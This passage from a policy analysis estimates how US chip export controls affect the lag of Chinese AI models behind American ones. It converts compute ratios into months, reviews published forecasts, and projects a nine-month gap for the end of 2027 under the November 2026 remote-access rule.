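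Huawei's results so far are modest. Measured in computing power, its expected output for 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Lin and Heim wrote in early 2025 that the Ascend 910B was only 1.2 times as good as the first Ascend 910, and attributed the small gain to export controls on chipmaking equipment. The controls on chips probably increased demand for Huawei's products while the controls on equipment limited how many it could make.

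### Real limits and temporary cover

Some of the reasons for the small gap would remain even if the controls worked perfectly. Chinese developers would still learn from American releases, and a compute advantage would still produce a shorter lead than many people assume. At a growth rate of 13.5 times a year, doubling the American advantage in compute adds only about three months to the Chinese lag. This weakens the case for the controls for anyone who expects them to keep Chinese models years behind.

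A three-month delay can still matter. At the recent pace of progress, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by more than three points in that time, more than twice as much as they did before September 2024. A government that wants time to fix software before hackers can use a new model may find even a short delay valuable.

Other reasons for the small gap only hide the effect of the controls. Distillation, for example, lets Chinese companies benefit from American compute they don't have. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House adviser Michael Kratsios called it a fragile foundation in April 2026 because American companies are getting better at preventing it. Their success is uncertain, given how much Anthropic's count rose between February and September. American compute is also divided among many companies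 and uses, which hides part of the advantage, but it will hide less if the leading laboratories keep increasing their share.

If efficient Chinese methods spread to American laboratories within months, the difference in compute will matter as much as before. If extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains, or if Chinese developers keep finding methods that work less well for their rivals, chip controls will lose much of their effect. A good test would be to train models with the same methods but different amounts of compute, then compare their scores on benchmarks that the best models have not nearly solved. K3's results can't settle the question because Moonshot changed its methods and increased its compute at the same time.

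## How can the effect of policy be separated from the effect of timing?

Separating the effect of policy from the effect of timing requires an estimate of how far Chinese models would trail American ones today if the United States had never restricted chip exports. Analysts can calculate this gap from the shortage of compute, or find developers who escaped the controls and see how far behind they are. Both approaches are rough, but they rule out some confident claims.

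### The policy effect and its delayed part

The policy effect is the capability gap on a given date minus the gap there would have been on that date without controls. If the best Chinese model trails by six months and would have trailed by four without controls, the policy effect is two months. The effect would be zero if the controls didn't change the gap, and negative if they narrowed it.

The delayed part is how much past restrictions will still widen the gap once the lag between investment and release has passed. It covers only chips that Chinese developers have already failed to get. If those missing chips will eventually widen the gap from six months to seven, the delayed part is one month. Chips that the same rule will keep from them next year don't count yet, because Washington may drop the rule or fail to enforce it.

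If investment came late, export controls therefore explain less of the observed gap than they appear to, but their effect will grow if the delay between buying chips and releasing models has not yet passed.

### Converting a compute shortage into months

Let R be American compute divided by Chinese compute, and let g be the factor by which training compute grows each year. If both sides grow at the same rate, Chinese developers reach today's American level after t years, where g^t = R. Solving for t and converting to months gives:

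months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations puts g at 4.2 since 2018. A 30% shortfall makes R equal to 1/0.7, or 1.43, which is worth about 3 months. A sixfold gap is worth about 15. If training compute grew only 2.5 times a year, as worldwide sales of AI compute have recently done, the sixfold gap would be worth about 23 months. (In the earlier stock-and-flow example a 30% shortfall cost seven months, because purchases there stayed constant and the country needed longer to make up the difference.)

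The formula gives the time needed to match American compute. Matching American capability takes less time because methods also improve. If better methods triple the effectiveness of compute each year, g becomes 12.6 and the sixfold gap corresponds to 8.5 months, close to the eight months calculated earlier.

The choice of R matters as much as the choice of g. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e for China leaves about 17.2 million for the rest of the world, a ratio of 6, but its range of 1.8 to 4.8 million allows ratios from 3 to 10. Barath Harithas's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by CSIS, counts chips instead of computing power and projects 14.3 million for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025. That ratio is only 3.1 because a weak chip counts as much as a strong one. Epoch AI's ownership figures give a ratio of about 14, but its figures for China leave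 out smuggled and rented chips.

| What the ratio compares | R | Months at g = 2.5 | Months at g = 4.2 | Months at g = 12.6 (compute and methods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China with and without a 30% shortfall | 1.43 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Number of AI chips in each country | 3.1 | 15 | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| Compute each country can use | 6 | 23 | 15 | 8.5 |
| Compute owned by the largest American companies and by Chinese ones | 14 | 35 | 22 | 12.5 |

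The measured gap in 2026 was about 4 to 8 months. That looks like a major Chinese engineering achievement when compared with 15 or 23 months, but there is much less to explain when it is compared with 8.5 months. The spread of methods is enough to explain the drop from 15 to 8.5 months, without any special Chinese skill.

### Why efficiency doesn't explain the rest

Kimi K3 trailed by 4.4 to 5.3 months, which still leaves a difference of three or four months between the calculated and measured lags. R compares national totals rather than training runs, so it would be a mistake to credit this difference to efficient Chinese methods.

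Harithas argues that what matters is whether China can gather enough chips for at least one laboratory to keep up, and he thinks it can for now. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, explain why a large total supply may not be enough. Huawei's chips could in theory perform 10^28 operations a year, about 20 times what Epoch AI thinks xAI used for Grok 4. But dozens of developers share the chips, and large Huawei clusters have achieved only a small part of their theoretical speed.

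Comparing individual training runs should be better. Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.6 × 10^25 operations for GPT-5 and 4.2 × 10^24 for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later. With methods included, the formula converts this ratio of 16 into a lag of 13 months, but K2 Thinking trailed by only 6.7 months. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the ratio to GPT-5 is 4.4 and the formula gives 7 months. Grok 3 complicates the comparison further. xAI used about 83 times as much compute for it as Moonshot used for K2 Thinking, but Grok 3, which was nine months older, scored six points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

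The number of unexplained months therefore depends on which two models one compares, and can fall to zero. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max speculative. Figures for single runs also omit earlier experiments and any American compute used to produce the answers a Chinese developer distilled. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a more promising measure, the compute each developer uses, whether it owns or rents the chips. This would at least give R for one laboratory relative to another.

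The controls can also affect efficiency, because testing new methods takes compute, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out. If Moonshot would have found more of these methods with more chips, the lost efficiency is part of the policy's effect. Adjusting for efficiency before estimating that effect removes part of it.

### A rough estimate from market share

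The formula is more useful for comparing China's actual compute with the compute it would have had without the controls. McGuire reports that Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls. If Chinese developers had held that share of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, they would have had 4 to 5 million instead of 2.8 million, a shortfall of 30–44%. At g = 4.2, that shortfall equals three to five months of compute growth, or about two to three months of capability once methods are included.

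This estimate is probably the right order of magnitude, but it is very uncertain. The shortfall nearly disappears if China had 4.8 million H100e, while the effect on capability is four to five months if it had 1.8 million. The revenue share also included chips for video games, and it might have fallen without any controls once American companies began spending so heavily. On the other hand, the calculation ignores the chips that China might have made with better lithography machines.

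Part of this effect had not yet appeared by the end of 2025, because a chip shortage at that time would mostly affect models released in 2026 and 2027.

### What each explanation predicts

The policy-failure explanation needs two rows in the table because its two versions make different predictions. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is close to the version in which chips matter less than Washington assumed. It acknowledges that controls limit Chinese compute but attributes DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data, not to the most advanced chips.

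| Explanation | Gap over time | Developers with old stock and developers that rent | After a rule is tightened | After a rule is relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure: chips matter less than Washington assumed | Unrelated to the rules | No difference | No change | No change |
| Failure: companies evade the rules | Unrelated to the rules while routes stay open | Both keep pace | No change, unless the rule closes a route in use | Little change, since buyers already get chips |
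| Delayed effect | Widens one lag after each rule that cuts supply | Renters fall behind first if the rule covers renting; otherwise owners do, as their stock ages | Widens after the lag | Narrows after the lag |
| Later investment | Steady, or narrows as Chinese spending catches up | No difference due to policy | No change | No change |

The columns on tightening and relaxing distinguish the explanations better than the gap over time does, since almost every explanation is consistent with a steady gap. Evasion and delayed effect can still look alike after a rule finally closes a loophole, because both predict that the gap will then widen. Their predictions differ for the years before the rule.

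Mixtures are also likely. China may have started late and lost compute to the controls, while smuggling made up for some of the loss.

### Developers outside the United States and China

A natural comparison is with non-American developers that could buy any chip. The French company Mistral released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025. It scored 134.9 on the ECI, compared with 146.8 for OpenAI's o3 and 141.8 for the version of DeepSeek-R1 released the same month. At 14 points a year, Mistral was about ten months behind o3 and DeepSeek about four.

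Mistral's free access to chips was evidently not enough to reach the frontier, so Chinese models might have lagged even without export controls. But Mistral is a poor comparison for China. scaling01 says that Europe has the money and talent but hasn't shown serious interest in competing, whereas several of China's largest companies have.

xAI suggests a different answer. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, years after OpenAI, and in July 2025 its Grok 4 scored 147.4, slightly more than o3. A late start therefore doesn't have to mean a permanent lag if a company can buy 100,000 chips at once. No Chinese company could legally do that with the same chips, which is some evidence against the pure later-investment explanation. xAI also had unusual access to capital, and an American company can hire from its rivals down the road.

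Economists who lack one good comparison sometimes build one from several. *Causal Inference Using Factor Models* (2026) describes one way to do this, the synthetic control method, in which the counterfactual is a weighted average of outcomes for units the policy didn't affect. For China, this would mean finding a weighted mix of countries whose gaps moved like China's before October 2022 and following that mix afterwards. Too few countries have frontier developers for this to work well, and the result would depend mostly on Mistral.

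### Chinese developers more and less exposed to the November 2026 rule

The remote-access rule allows a better comparison between developers that rent most of their training compute abroad, such as Moonshot, and those that depend less on renting, such as DeepSeek. ByteDance is also exposed to the rule because it has rented Blackwell chips from a company based in Malaysia, according to Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026).

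The usual method is difference-in-differences, which measures how far each group departs from its own earlier trend and subtracts one departure from the other. If Moonshot were six ECI points below its trend at the end of 2027 and DeepSeek two points below its own, the estimated effect would be four points, or about three and a half months. The subtraction would remove the effect of anything that slowed both companies equally.

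In July 2026, four months before the rule, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year and Z.ai 16.2. It also fitted a trend line for all leading Chinese models, which projected that they would reach 161 points on 7 March 2027, with a 90% band from late December to mid-June. Because the line predates the rule, nobody can have adjusted it to suit a conclusion about the rule. The projected date should probably be a little earlier, since the line used a preliminary K3 score that was almost two points too low. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in the week the rule took effect (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*), so that model provides an almost ideal last measurement for Alibaba before the rule.

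The main weakness is the small number of companies. Each ECI score has a 90% margin of about 2.5 points. A comparison of two companies before and after the rule uses four scores, so the margins combine to about 5 points, or more than four months. Three companies on each side would reduce this to about 2.9 points, or two and a half months, if the errors were independent.

The groups also affect each other. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance had moved training to data centres in Southeast Asia after Washington tightened the rules in April 2025. If Moonshot now moves training back to China and competes for Huawei chips there, DeepSeek will have to pay more or wait longer for them. The rule would then slow DeepSeek too, and the comparison would understate the rule's effect.

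Comparing Z.ai with Alibaba could help separate the effect of the chip rule from that of the American crackdown on distillation, which The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes. Z.ai is probably more exposed to the chip rule, but Anthropic attributed about 44 times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Z.ai. A slowdown only at Z.ai would therefore suggest that chips were the cause, while one only at Alibaba would suggest the distillation crackdown. This would be weak evidence at best, because Anthropic's counts are hard to compare.

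### Dating each event by its own lag

An analyst can also look at the gap after each rule change, allowing for the lag in the channel it affects. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that a control may slow the training of future models but can't stop a laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. The table adds 14 to 22 months to the dates of rules on owned chips, and counts from the February 2027 deadline for renting.

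| Change | When models should show it | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: A100 and H100 restricted | December 2023 to August 2024 | A800 and H800 stayed legal |
| October 2023: A800 and H800 restricted | December 2024 to August 2025 | H20 and renting stayed legal |
| April 2025: H20 banned | June 2026 to February 2027 | Companies moved training abroad |
| January 2026: H200 allowed | March to November 2027 | No sales by mid-May 2026 |
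| May 2026: guidance on subsidiaries | Late July 2027 to March 2028 | The requirement dates from 2023 |
| November 2026: renting restricted | Mid-July to mid-December 2027 | BIS may grant licences or change the threshold |

If the gaps in the two closed windows reflected policy alone, they would imply, absurdly, that the leaky 2022 rule hurt China badly and the stricter 2023 rule helped it. In the first window, DeepSeek-V2 trailed by 13.8 months, the largest gap on record. In the second, V3 trailed by 3.4 months and R1 by less.

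The result in each window depends on only a few models, and other events at the time could also have affected it. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips it had bought before the second rule, so the usual lag between buying chips and releasing a model doesn't fit the most important model in that window. Still, anyone who predicted in October 2023 that the gap would widen by mid-2025 was wrong about the date.

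The H200 decision can also help test methods for separating the two effects. Fenwick, a law firm, describes the rule of 15 January 2026, which opened the way for sales but required exporters to verify that buyers would not pass on models trained on the chips to users unknown to BIS. That condition is hard to reconcile with publishing a model's weights. Brookings notes that Beijing's objections also held up sales, so the rule resembles a placebo in a medical trial. If the chips never arrived, and a method still finds that permission to buy them improved Chinese models in 2027, the method is flawed.

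The May guidance is hard to use to separate the effect of policy from that of timing because it resolved almost a year of uncertainty, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*. Cautious sellers may have stopped well before May, and others only afterwards. The November rule has a similar problem, since Morrison Foerster says it makes contestable claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals. BIS is also taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

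### Published estimates

Some researchers have applied these designs to outcomes other than model capability. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted forks, which are copies of a project that users make to work on it, in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the chip rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

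Compared with the week before each event, weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 in the Chinese group and 0.012 in the American one, a difference-in-differences of 0.131. Jin and colleagues also compared language-model projects with other software to check whether the increase was part of a general rise in Chinese activity. They interpret the pattern as a shift towards open models that developers can run locally.

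The study's method of identifying countries is a serious weakness. It assigns a fork to China if it happened at or before hour 17 and to the United States if it happened later. If the hours are in universal time, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese group includes Europe's whole working day and the morning in New York. One of the four events was mainly a subsidy law, and DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after another of them. The increase may be real, but it measures interest in open models, not how many months the controls delayed China.

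Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese researchers published more on saving compute, relative to American researchers, after the 2022 rule. They compared the number of papers from each country, so if Chinese research was growing faster in every field, the difference would have widened in this one too. Comparing the share of each country's papers devoted to efficiency would be a better test.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that controls hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. Companies that had lost a supplier and needed a replacement would be expected to do both, whether or not the replacement was any good. Neither result measures the effect of the policy in months.

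### Other causes that change at the same time

Apart from the export controls, the most obvious possible cause is higher American spending. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, and cited a Goldman Sachs projection of nine times by 2027. But he thinks Chinese companies spend less mainly because they can't get the chips to fill a data centre. If so, low Chinese spending is one of the ways the controls work, and subtracting the effect of spending would remove part of the effect of the controls.

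Goldman also expected Chinese spending to remain largely stagnant, but Chan reports that Alibaba's capital expenditure rose 60% in the third quarter of 2026, to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion). Chinese companies can evidently find more to spend on despite the shortage, at least for a while.

The same difficulty applies to private investment. Chinese startups raise less than OpenAI or Anthropic, partly because investors in China have less money to put into them and partly, perhaps, because a startup that can't buy chips is a worse investment. Liang Wenfeng's remark that money was never DeepSeek's problem suggests that chips limited the company more than funding did, but DeepSeek is unusual in being funded by its founder's hedge fund.

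Beijing's refusal of the H200 could matter as much as any American rule. In a case McGuire considered, Nvidia would have sold China three million H200s in 2026, roughly doubling the 2.8 million H100e Chinese developers already had. By the formula, that is worth about six months of compute, though Nvidia might never have supplied so many chips. Whether this loss counts as an effect of American policy depends on why Beijing refused. McGuire called its earlier refusal of the H20 almost certainly a negotiating tactic, and without American controls there would have been nothing to negotiate. But if Beijing mainly wanted customers for Huawei, it might have restricted imports anyway. The policy effect should therefore be estimated both with and without the loss.

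Memory shortages have mixed causes too. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make parts for up to 1.5 million AI processors in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of high-bandwidth memory. The December 2024 rule is one reason for the shortage. Nvidia and its competitors also need this memory, so Huawei might have struggled to buy enough of it even without the rule.

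Finally, the controls may have made Chinese compute harder to count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that they encouraged Chinese owners to keep their machines secret, particularly those containing smuggled chips. It found little effect on its own data, since the number of Chinese systems it recorded rose again in 2024. But if secrecy grows whenever the US tightens the controls, Chinese compute will appear to fall even when it hasn't.

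### Can "the effect is still to come" ever be refuted?

Critics object that no result could disprove the delayed-effect explanation, because weak Chinese models would be taken as evidence that the controls worked and strong ones as evidence that they haven't worked yet. This is a fair complaint about many statements on the subject. Chris Miller wrote in AI Frontiers in July 2025 that the gap in access to chips could grow "over the next year or two" and let American companies train significantly better models. He gave a time frame but didn't say how large the effect would be, so readers can't tell what result would have proved him wrong. The official announcement of the November 2026 rule gives neither a time frame nor a size. It says only that the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Harithas had warned that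 without well-defined measures of success, people would hail the controls one moment and vilify them the next.

Predictions about the effect of the controls should specify its date and size in advance. Suppose a defender of the controls predicts that Moonshot will lose half its training compute by the end of February 2027. R would then double, which corresponds to about three months of capability if methods are included and six months if they are not. Moonshot's best model in the second half of 2027 should therefore score 4 to 7 ECI points below its earlier trend. If the model is on the trend, the prediction has failed.

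This prediction can also fail much sooner. The lag applies to models, but a working rule should reduce chip deliveries or rented compute almost immediately. If Moonshot still has all its rented chips in March 2027, through licences or a new intermediary, there is no delayed effect to wait for. Checking compute first therefore shows whether a policy is slow to affect models or does not restrict compute at all.

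If existing stocks of chips delay the full shortage, defenders of export controls can reasonably expect the effect to keep growing, but they should then predict how large it will be after one year and after two.

The policy-failure explanation also becomes untestable if its supporters treat every strong Chinese model as evidence that chips don't matter and every weak one as evidence that distillation has become harder. Someone who thinks clever engineering can replace chips should be willing to predict that Moonshot will stay on its trend after losing half its compute.

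## How should a forecast treat a change in the controls?

Three published forecasts about Chinese compute and Chinese models have proved partly wrong, each at a different point between a US rule and the release of a Chinese model. Their errors show what a forecast for the November 2026 rule needs to include.

### Three forecasts and how they did

In *The US-China AI Gap Widens in 2026*, Kevin Xu (2024) based his prediction on how long new hardware takes to install. When he wrote in October 2024, Nvidia had already sold a year's supply of its Blackwell chips, and he expected a Blackwell system to take about a year to set up. He therefore expected American models trained on Blackwell to appear in 2026. Chinese companies could not import the chips, but Xu said his prediction could be wrong if they rented such chips abroad.

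Measured in months, the gap has not widened. Kimi K3 trailed by 4.4 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in July 2026, while the best Chinese model of November 2025 trailed by 6.7. The percentage gap that ChinaTechNews and China Daily reported also fell. In September, Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The gap in ECI points fits Xu better. It grew from 4.2 in November 2025 to 7.6 in April 2026, although K3 then cut it to 5.2.

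Xu's exception also came true, since Nvidia chips abroad were reportedly decisive for K3 (KIberblick). Renting them was legal when he wrote, so his exception required no change in the law. His forecast depended on Washington closing the rental route in time, but Washington closed it only in November 2026. A forecaster who names an exception should say how likely it is. If current law already allows the exception, it probably belongs in the main forecast.

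In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim forecast that China would match American model capabilities in 2025 but remain far behind in total compute. The compute forecast was right. Heim estimated that the United States had 77% of the world's compute and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4, though he also wrote of a roughly tenfold advantage. Rhodium Group estimates a ratio of about six for 2026.

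Heim's claim about models was wrong on broad tests. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models still trailed by several months or more, and he blamed both the controls and limited capital. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said the gap "may be widening", according to Egypt Independent. Heim wrote three months after DeepSeek released R1, when the gap was close to its smallest. A forecast should start from the average gap over several releases.

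Heim's reasoning has held up better than his prediction. He compared compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many or sell them widely. A national shortage of compute should therefore reduce the number of frontier developers, experiments and users before it affects the best single model. Heim expected the controls to matter more if training clusters kept growing. He estimated that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s.

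Erich Grunewald forecast that legal imports of Nvidia's H200 would supply about 60% of the compute China added in 2026. Washington allowed the sales in January on several conditions, including a cap, published in the Federal Register, that limited shipments to China and Macau to half of what American customers received. Beijing then blocked the imports.

If every other channel delivered what Grunewald expected, China added only 40% as much compute as he forecast. If he had given Beijing an even chance of refusing, the average would have been 70% of his original forecast, an amount that neither decision would have produced. When so much depends on one government's choice, a forecast should give a figure and a probability for each outcome.

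### A procedure

The following steps guard against these errors.

1. Split Chinese compute into legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented chips. Estimate how much the rule takes from each, and whether it removes chips already in use or only prevents new purchases.
2. Apply each channel's own lag, from months for rented compute to several years for chipmaking equipment.
3. Allow for evasion and for Beijing's response. Evasion needs a wide range because single cases can be enormous. Heim estimated that the processors TSMC made for Huawei through a proxy company gave China the equivalent of a million H100s, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggled chips. Beijing's choices need separate scenarios.
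4. Estimate how much compute the best-placed Chinese developer can put into one training run. The capability gap depends on the best Chinese model, so other companies can lose most of their chips without changing it.
5. Convert the loss into months, then adjust for more efficient methods and for distillation.
6. State the gap as a range, on a named measure and at a named date.

A forecaster should also state separately how much of the gap comes from the rule.

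### Rhodium's scenarios in months

Rhodium Group has published two scenarios for American policy. In the strict one, the United States enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The ratio of American installed compute to the compute available to Chinese firms then rises from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030 it is 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly and 5 if it grows fast. In the transactional scenario, the United States lets Chinese companies rent chips only through the large American cloud companies. The ratio peaks at 7 in 2027, then falls by 2030 to 5 if Chinese chip production grows slowly and 3 if it grows fast.

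The table uses the months formula to show how far each ratio would move the gap from today's ratio of 6.

| Scenario | Ratio | Months, if training compute and methods together grow 12.6-fold a year | Months, if compute alone grows 4.2-fold | Months, if compute alone grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional, 2027 | 7 | +0.7 | +1.3 | +2.0 |
| Strict, 2027 | 12 | +3.3 | +5.8 | +9.1 |
| Transactional, 2030, slow Chinese chip growth | 5 | −0.9 | −1.5 | −2.4 |
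| Transactional, 2030, fast Chinese chip growth | 3 | −3.3 | −5.8 | −9.1 |
| Strict, 2030, slow Chinese chip growth | 17 | +4.9 | +8.7 | +13.6 |
| Strict, 2030, fast Chinese chip growth | 5 | −0.9 | −1.5 | −2.4 |

All else equal, doubling the ratio therefore adds about six months of compute at 4.2-fold annual growth and about nine months at 2.5-fold. The column that includes methods is the better guide to capability as long as Chinese developers learn new methods about as fast as American ones do. If American companies kept their methods secret, the true figure would move towards the compute-only columns.

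### A forecast for the November 2026 rule

The rule mainly affects rented chips. ChinaTalk counts about 2.84 million H100-equivalents (H100e) that Chinese developers could use at the end of 2025, of which about 1.03 million were rented. Losing all the rented chips would raise the ratio of US to Chinese compute from 6 to about 9.4. To reach Rhodium's figure of 12, the United States would also have to reduce smuggling or add chips much faster than China does. Withdrawing the H200 licences would remove no compute if the chips never arrived.

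Rhodium's ratios count compute that is already installed, so the only remaining delay is the five to ten months from training to release. The loss of rented chips should show in models released between mid-July and mid-December 2027. If the ratio reached 12 only at the end of 2027, the full effect would not appear until the second half of 2028.

Some rented compute will probably remain available. Under the rule, BIS will review licence applications case by case, so it can relax the policy without changing the text. Data centres in the United States are another source. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), sales to companies operating there are not exports, even if the buyer has a foreign parent, so BIS has limited tools to restrict remote access to those data centres.

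Chinese companies could also rent below the threshold. The threshold counts linked data centres together, so Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers. Matching the compute of K3's reported 20,000-chip cluster would take about 26 separate sites just under the limit. Those sites could serve users and run small experiments, but they could not share one training run without becoming linked.

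The evidence on smuggling is conflicting. A researcher cited by EconoTimes thinks smuggling peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025, although better concealment could also explain the apparent decline. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026. They point to average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 per server on the Malaysian and Indonesian routes, far too high for ordinary machines. At the prices in Epoch AI's smuggling cases, $11 billion would buy roughly 480,000 to 720,000 H100e. A year of smuggling at that rate would bring in about half to two-thirds of the compute that the whole rental market held at the end of 2025. Some of the trade must be in ordinary servers, so the amount smuggled is probably lower.

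For now, suppliers seem to be doing more than the rule requires. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. Data centres with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. The rental price of a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This 7% fall is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, but new supply could also have caused it.

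Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint, told Bloomberg that China could respond to US controls by restricting rare earths, whose processing it dominates, or by sanctioning companies that depend on Chinese suppliers. If this pressure worked, Washington might grant more licences and move towards Rhodium's transactional scenario. Rhodium thinks a muddled path between its two scenarios may be most likely, partly because the White House fears retaliation.

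Without any rented chips, Chinese developers would still have about 1.8 million H100e by ChinaTalk's count. A cluster the size of K3's is about 1% of that, and one with five times as many chips would be less than 6%. So the rule can't by itself stop China from training one large model, if Beijing or the big cloud companies give a single developer enough chips. But much of the remaining stock is H20s and Ascends scattered across many data centres, and the companies that own them want them for their own products.

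If half the rented compute remains available, the average Chinese developer loses about one month of capability. If none does, it loses about two months, or nearly four if better methods don't help Chinese developers catch up. The best Chinese developer might lose nothing. Adding 1.5 months to the forecast for the end of 2027, with a range from zero to four, seems reasonable.

Z.ai says that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm this, the design would save a lot of memory and probably some compute. It would narrow the gap between Chinese and American models only until American developers adopted something similar, so the central forecast excludes it.

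American companies are restricting distillation, which has the opposite effect and lengthens the lag. Researchers at DeepSeek estimated that ending distillation completely would add three to six months to their lag. The safeguards are unlikely to work completely, so a fair central guess is 1.5 months, a third of the 4.5-month midpoint.

Chinese models were about six months behind in 2026, give or take two. Adding 1.5 months for compute and 1.5 for distillation gives a forecast gap of nine months on 31 December 2027. If the errors in these figures are independent, the range is about six to twelve months. The errors may be related, because a government that enforces the chip rule strictly will probably also help companies stop distillation. The starting figure leaves out any widening of the gap caused by chips China failed to get in 2025 and 2026, so nine months is perhaps slightly too low.

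If the American frontier kept rising by 14 points a year on the ECI, it would reach about 184 at the end of 2027. Being nine months behind would then mean a score of about 173, with a range of 170 to 177. The November rule accounts for only 1.5 of the nine months.

The same method gives a gap of about 11 months at the end of 2028 under Rhodium's strict scenario and 8 months under its transactional one. This three-month difference is no larger than the uncertainty in either figure, so a single measurement of the gap in 2028 will be weak evidence of which policy worked better.

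### Why Chinese chip production matters more by 2030

Under strict enforcement, the ratio is 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly and 5 if it grows fast, a difference of almost six months of capability. The choice of policy matters just as much if production grows slowly, because the transactional scenario also lowers the ratio from 17 to 5. If production grows fast, the transactional scenario lowers the ratio only from 5 to 3, a difference of about two and a half months.

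Two of Rhodium's outcomes for 2030 have the same ratio of 5: strict enforcement with fast Chinese production, and a transactional policy with slow production. If strict enforcement caused the fast production, it would leave the United States no further ahead in 2030 than the transactional policy would, although the US lead would have been larger in the years before. Critics of the controls expect roughly this. The likelihood of that outcome depends on whether Chinese factories lack customers, which the controls would provide, or tools and memory, which the controls also restrict.

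The current evidence favours slow growth in Chinese chip production. According to Hudson Institute testimony from June 2026, Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and Huawei's newest chip, the 950PR, still trailed the H100 of 2022. High-bandwidth memory also remains scarce in China. But past forecasts of Chinese production have been both too high and too low.

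Rhodium also raises recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. The months formula assumes both sides progress at the same rate. If AI speeds up research equally everywhere, each doubling of the compute ratio corresponds to a lead of fewer months, although more progress happens in each month. If the side with more compute speeds up more, the gap could grow without any new rule. Rhodium describes this as an open question, on which Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls expect a decisive lead and Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects ordinary progress. The figures for 2030 are therefore much less reliable than those for 2027.

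### Nine months, and a wider lead by July 2027

Ahmed and others have used a figure of up to nine months in headlines about export controls. It matches the forecast above mostly by coincidence, so it offers little support. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October 2026, before the remote-access rule existed, that their lag of three to six months could grow to nine if they lost all access to distillation.

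Their figure therefore doesn't measure the effect of the chip rule. If distillation ended completely and all rented compute disappeared, the losses would add up to about 11 months, or more if they reinforced each other.

In late July 2026, Froman asked Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations whether the American advantage would hold or grow within a year, and McGuire answered "Expand." He had just estimated the gap at six to eight months, so a gap of more than eight months at the end of July 2027 would clearly prove him right. McGuire wanted Washington to cut off China's access to American compute, but he didn't make his prediction conditional on that.

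His deadline is slightly too early to test the November rule, which should start to affect models only in mid-July. If the gap has passed eight months by his deadline, the more likely causes are distillation safeguards, a delayed shortage of owned chips, or faster American progress. By the method above, his prediction is somewhat more likely to come true than not.

### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

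Some of the most useful developments to watch are political. Congress is considering bills such as the Remote Access Security Act and the Chip Security Act, which the American Action Forum describes as attempts to close gaps in the rules. A law that covered data centres inside the United States would cut off more of the compute that Chinese developers rent. Xi Jinping is due to visit the United States in December 2026, and the two governments could instead agree to loosen licensing.

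| Date | Observation | Change to the forecast gap |
|---|---|---|
| After 19 January 2027 | BIS raises the compute threshold once comments close | Down by up to 1.5 months for the end of 2027 |
| March 2027 | BIS has licensed most data centres with Chinese customers | Down by about a month |
| March 2027 | BIS has refused most of them, and other customers have taken over the clusters | Up by about half a month, or more if Moonshot finds no replacement |
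| First half of 2027 | Costly server shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia to China fall, with no rise elsewhere | Up for 2028 |
| Mid-June 2027 | No Chinese model has reached 161 on the ECI | Up, but mostly for reasons other than the rule |
| End of July 2027 | The gap is above eight months | Up, and McGuire was right |
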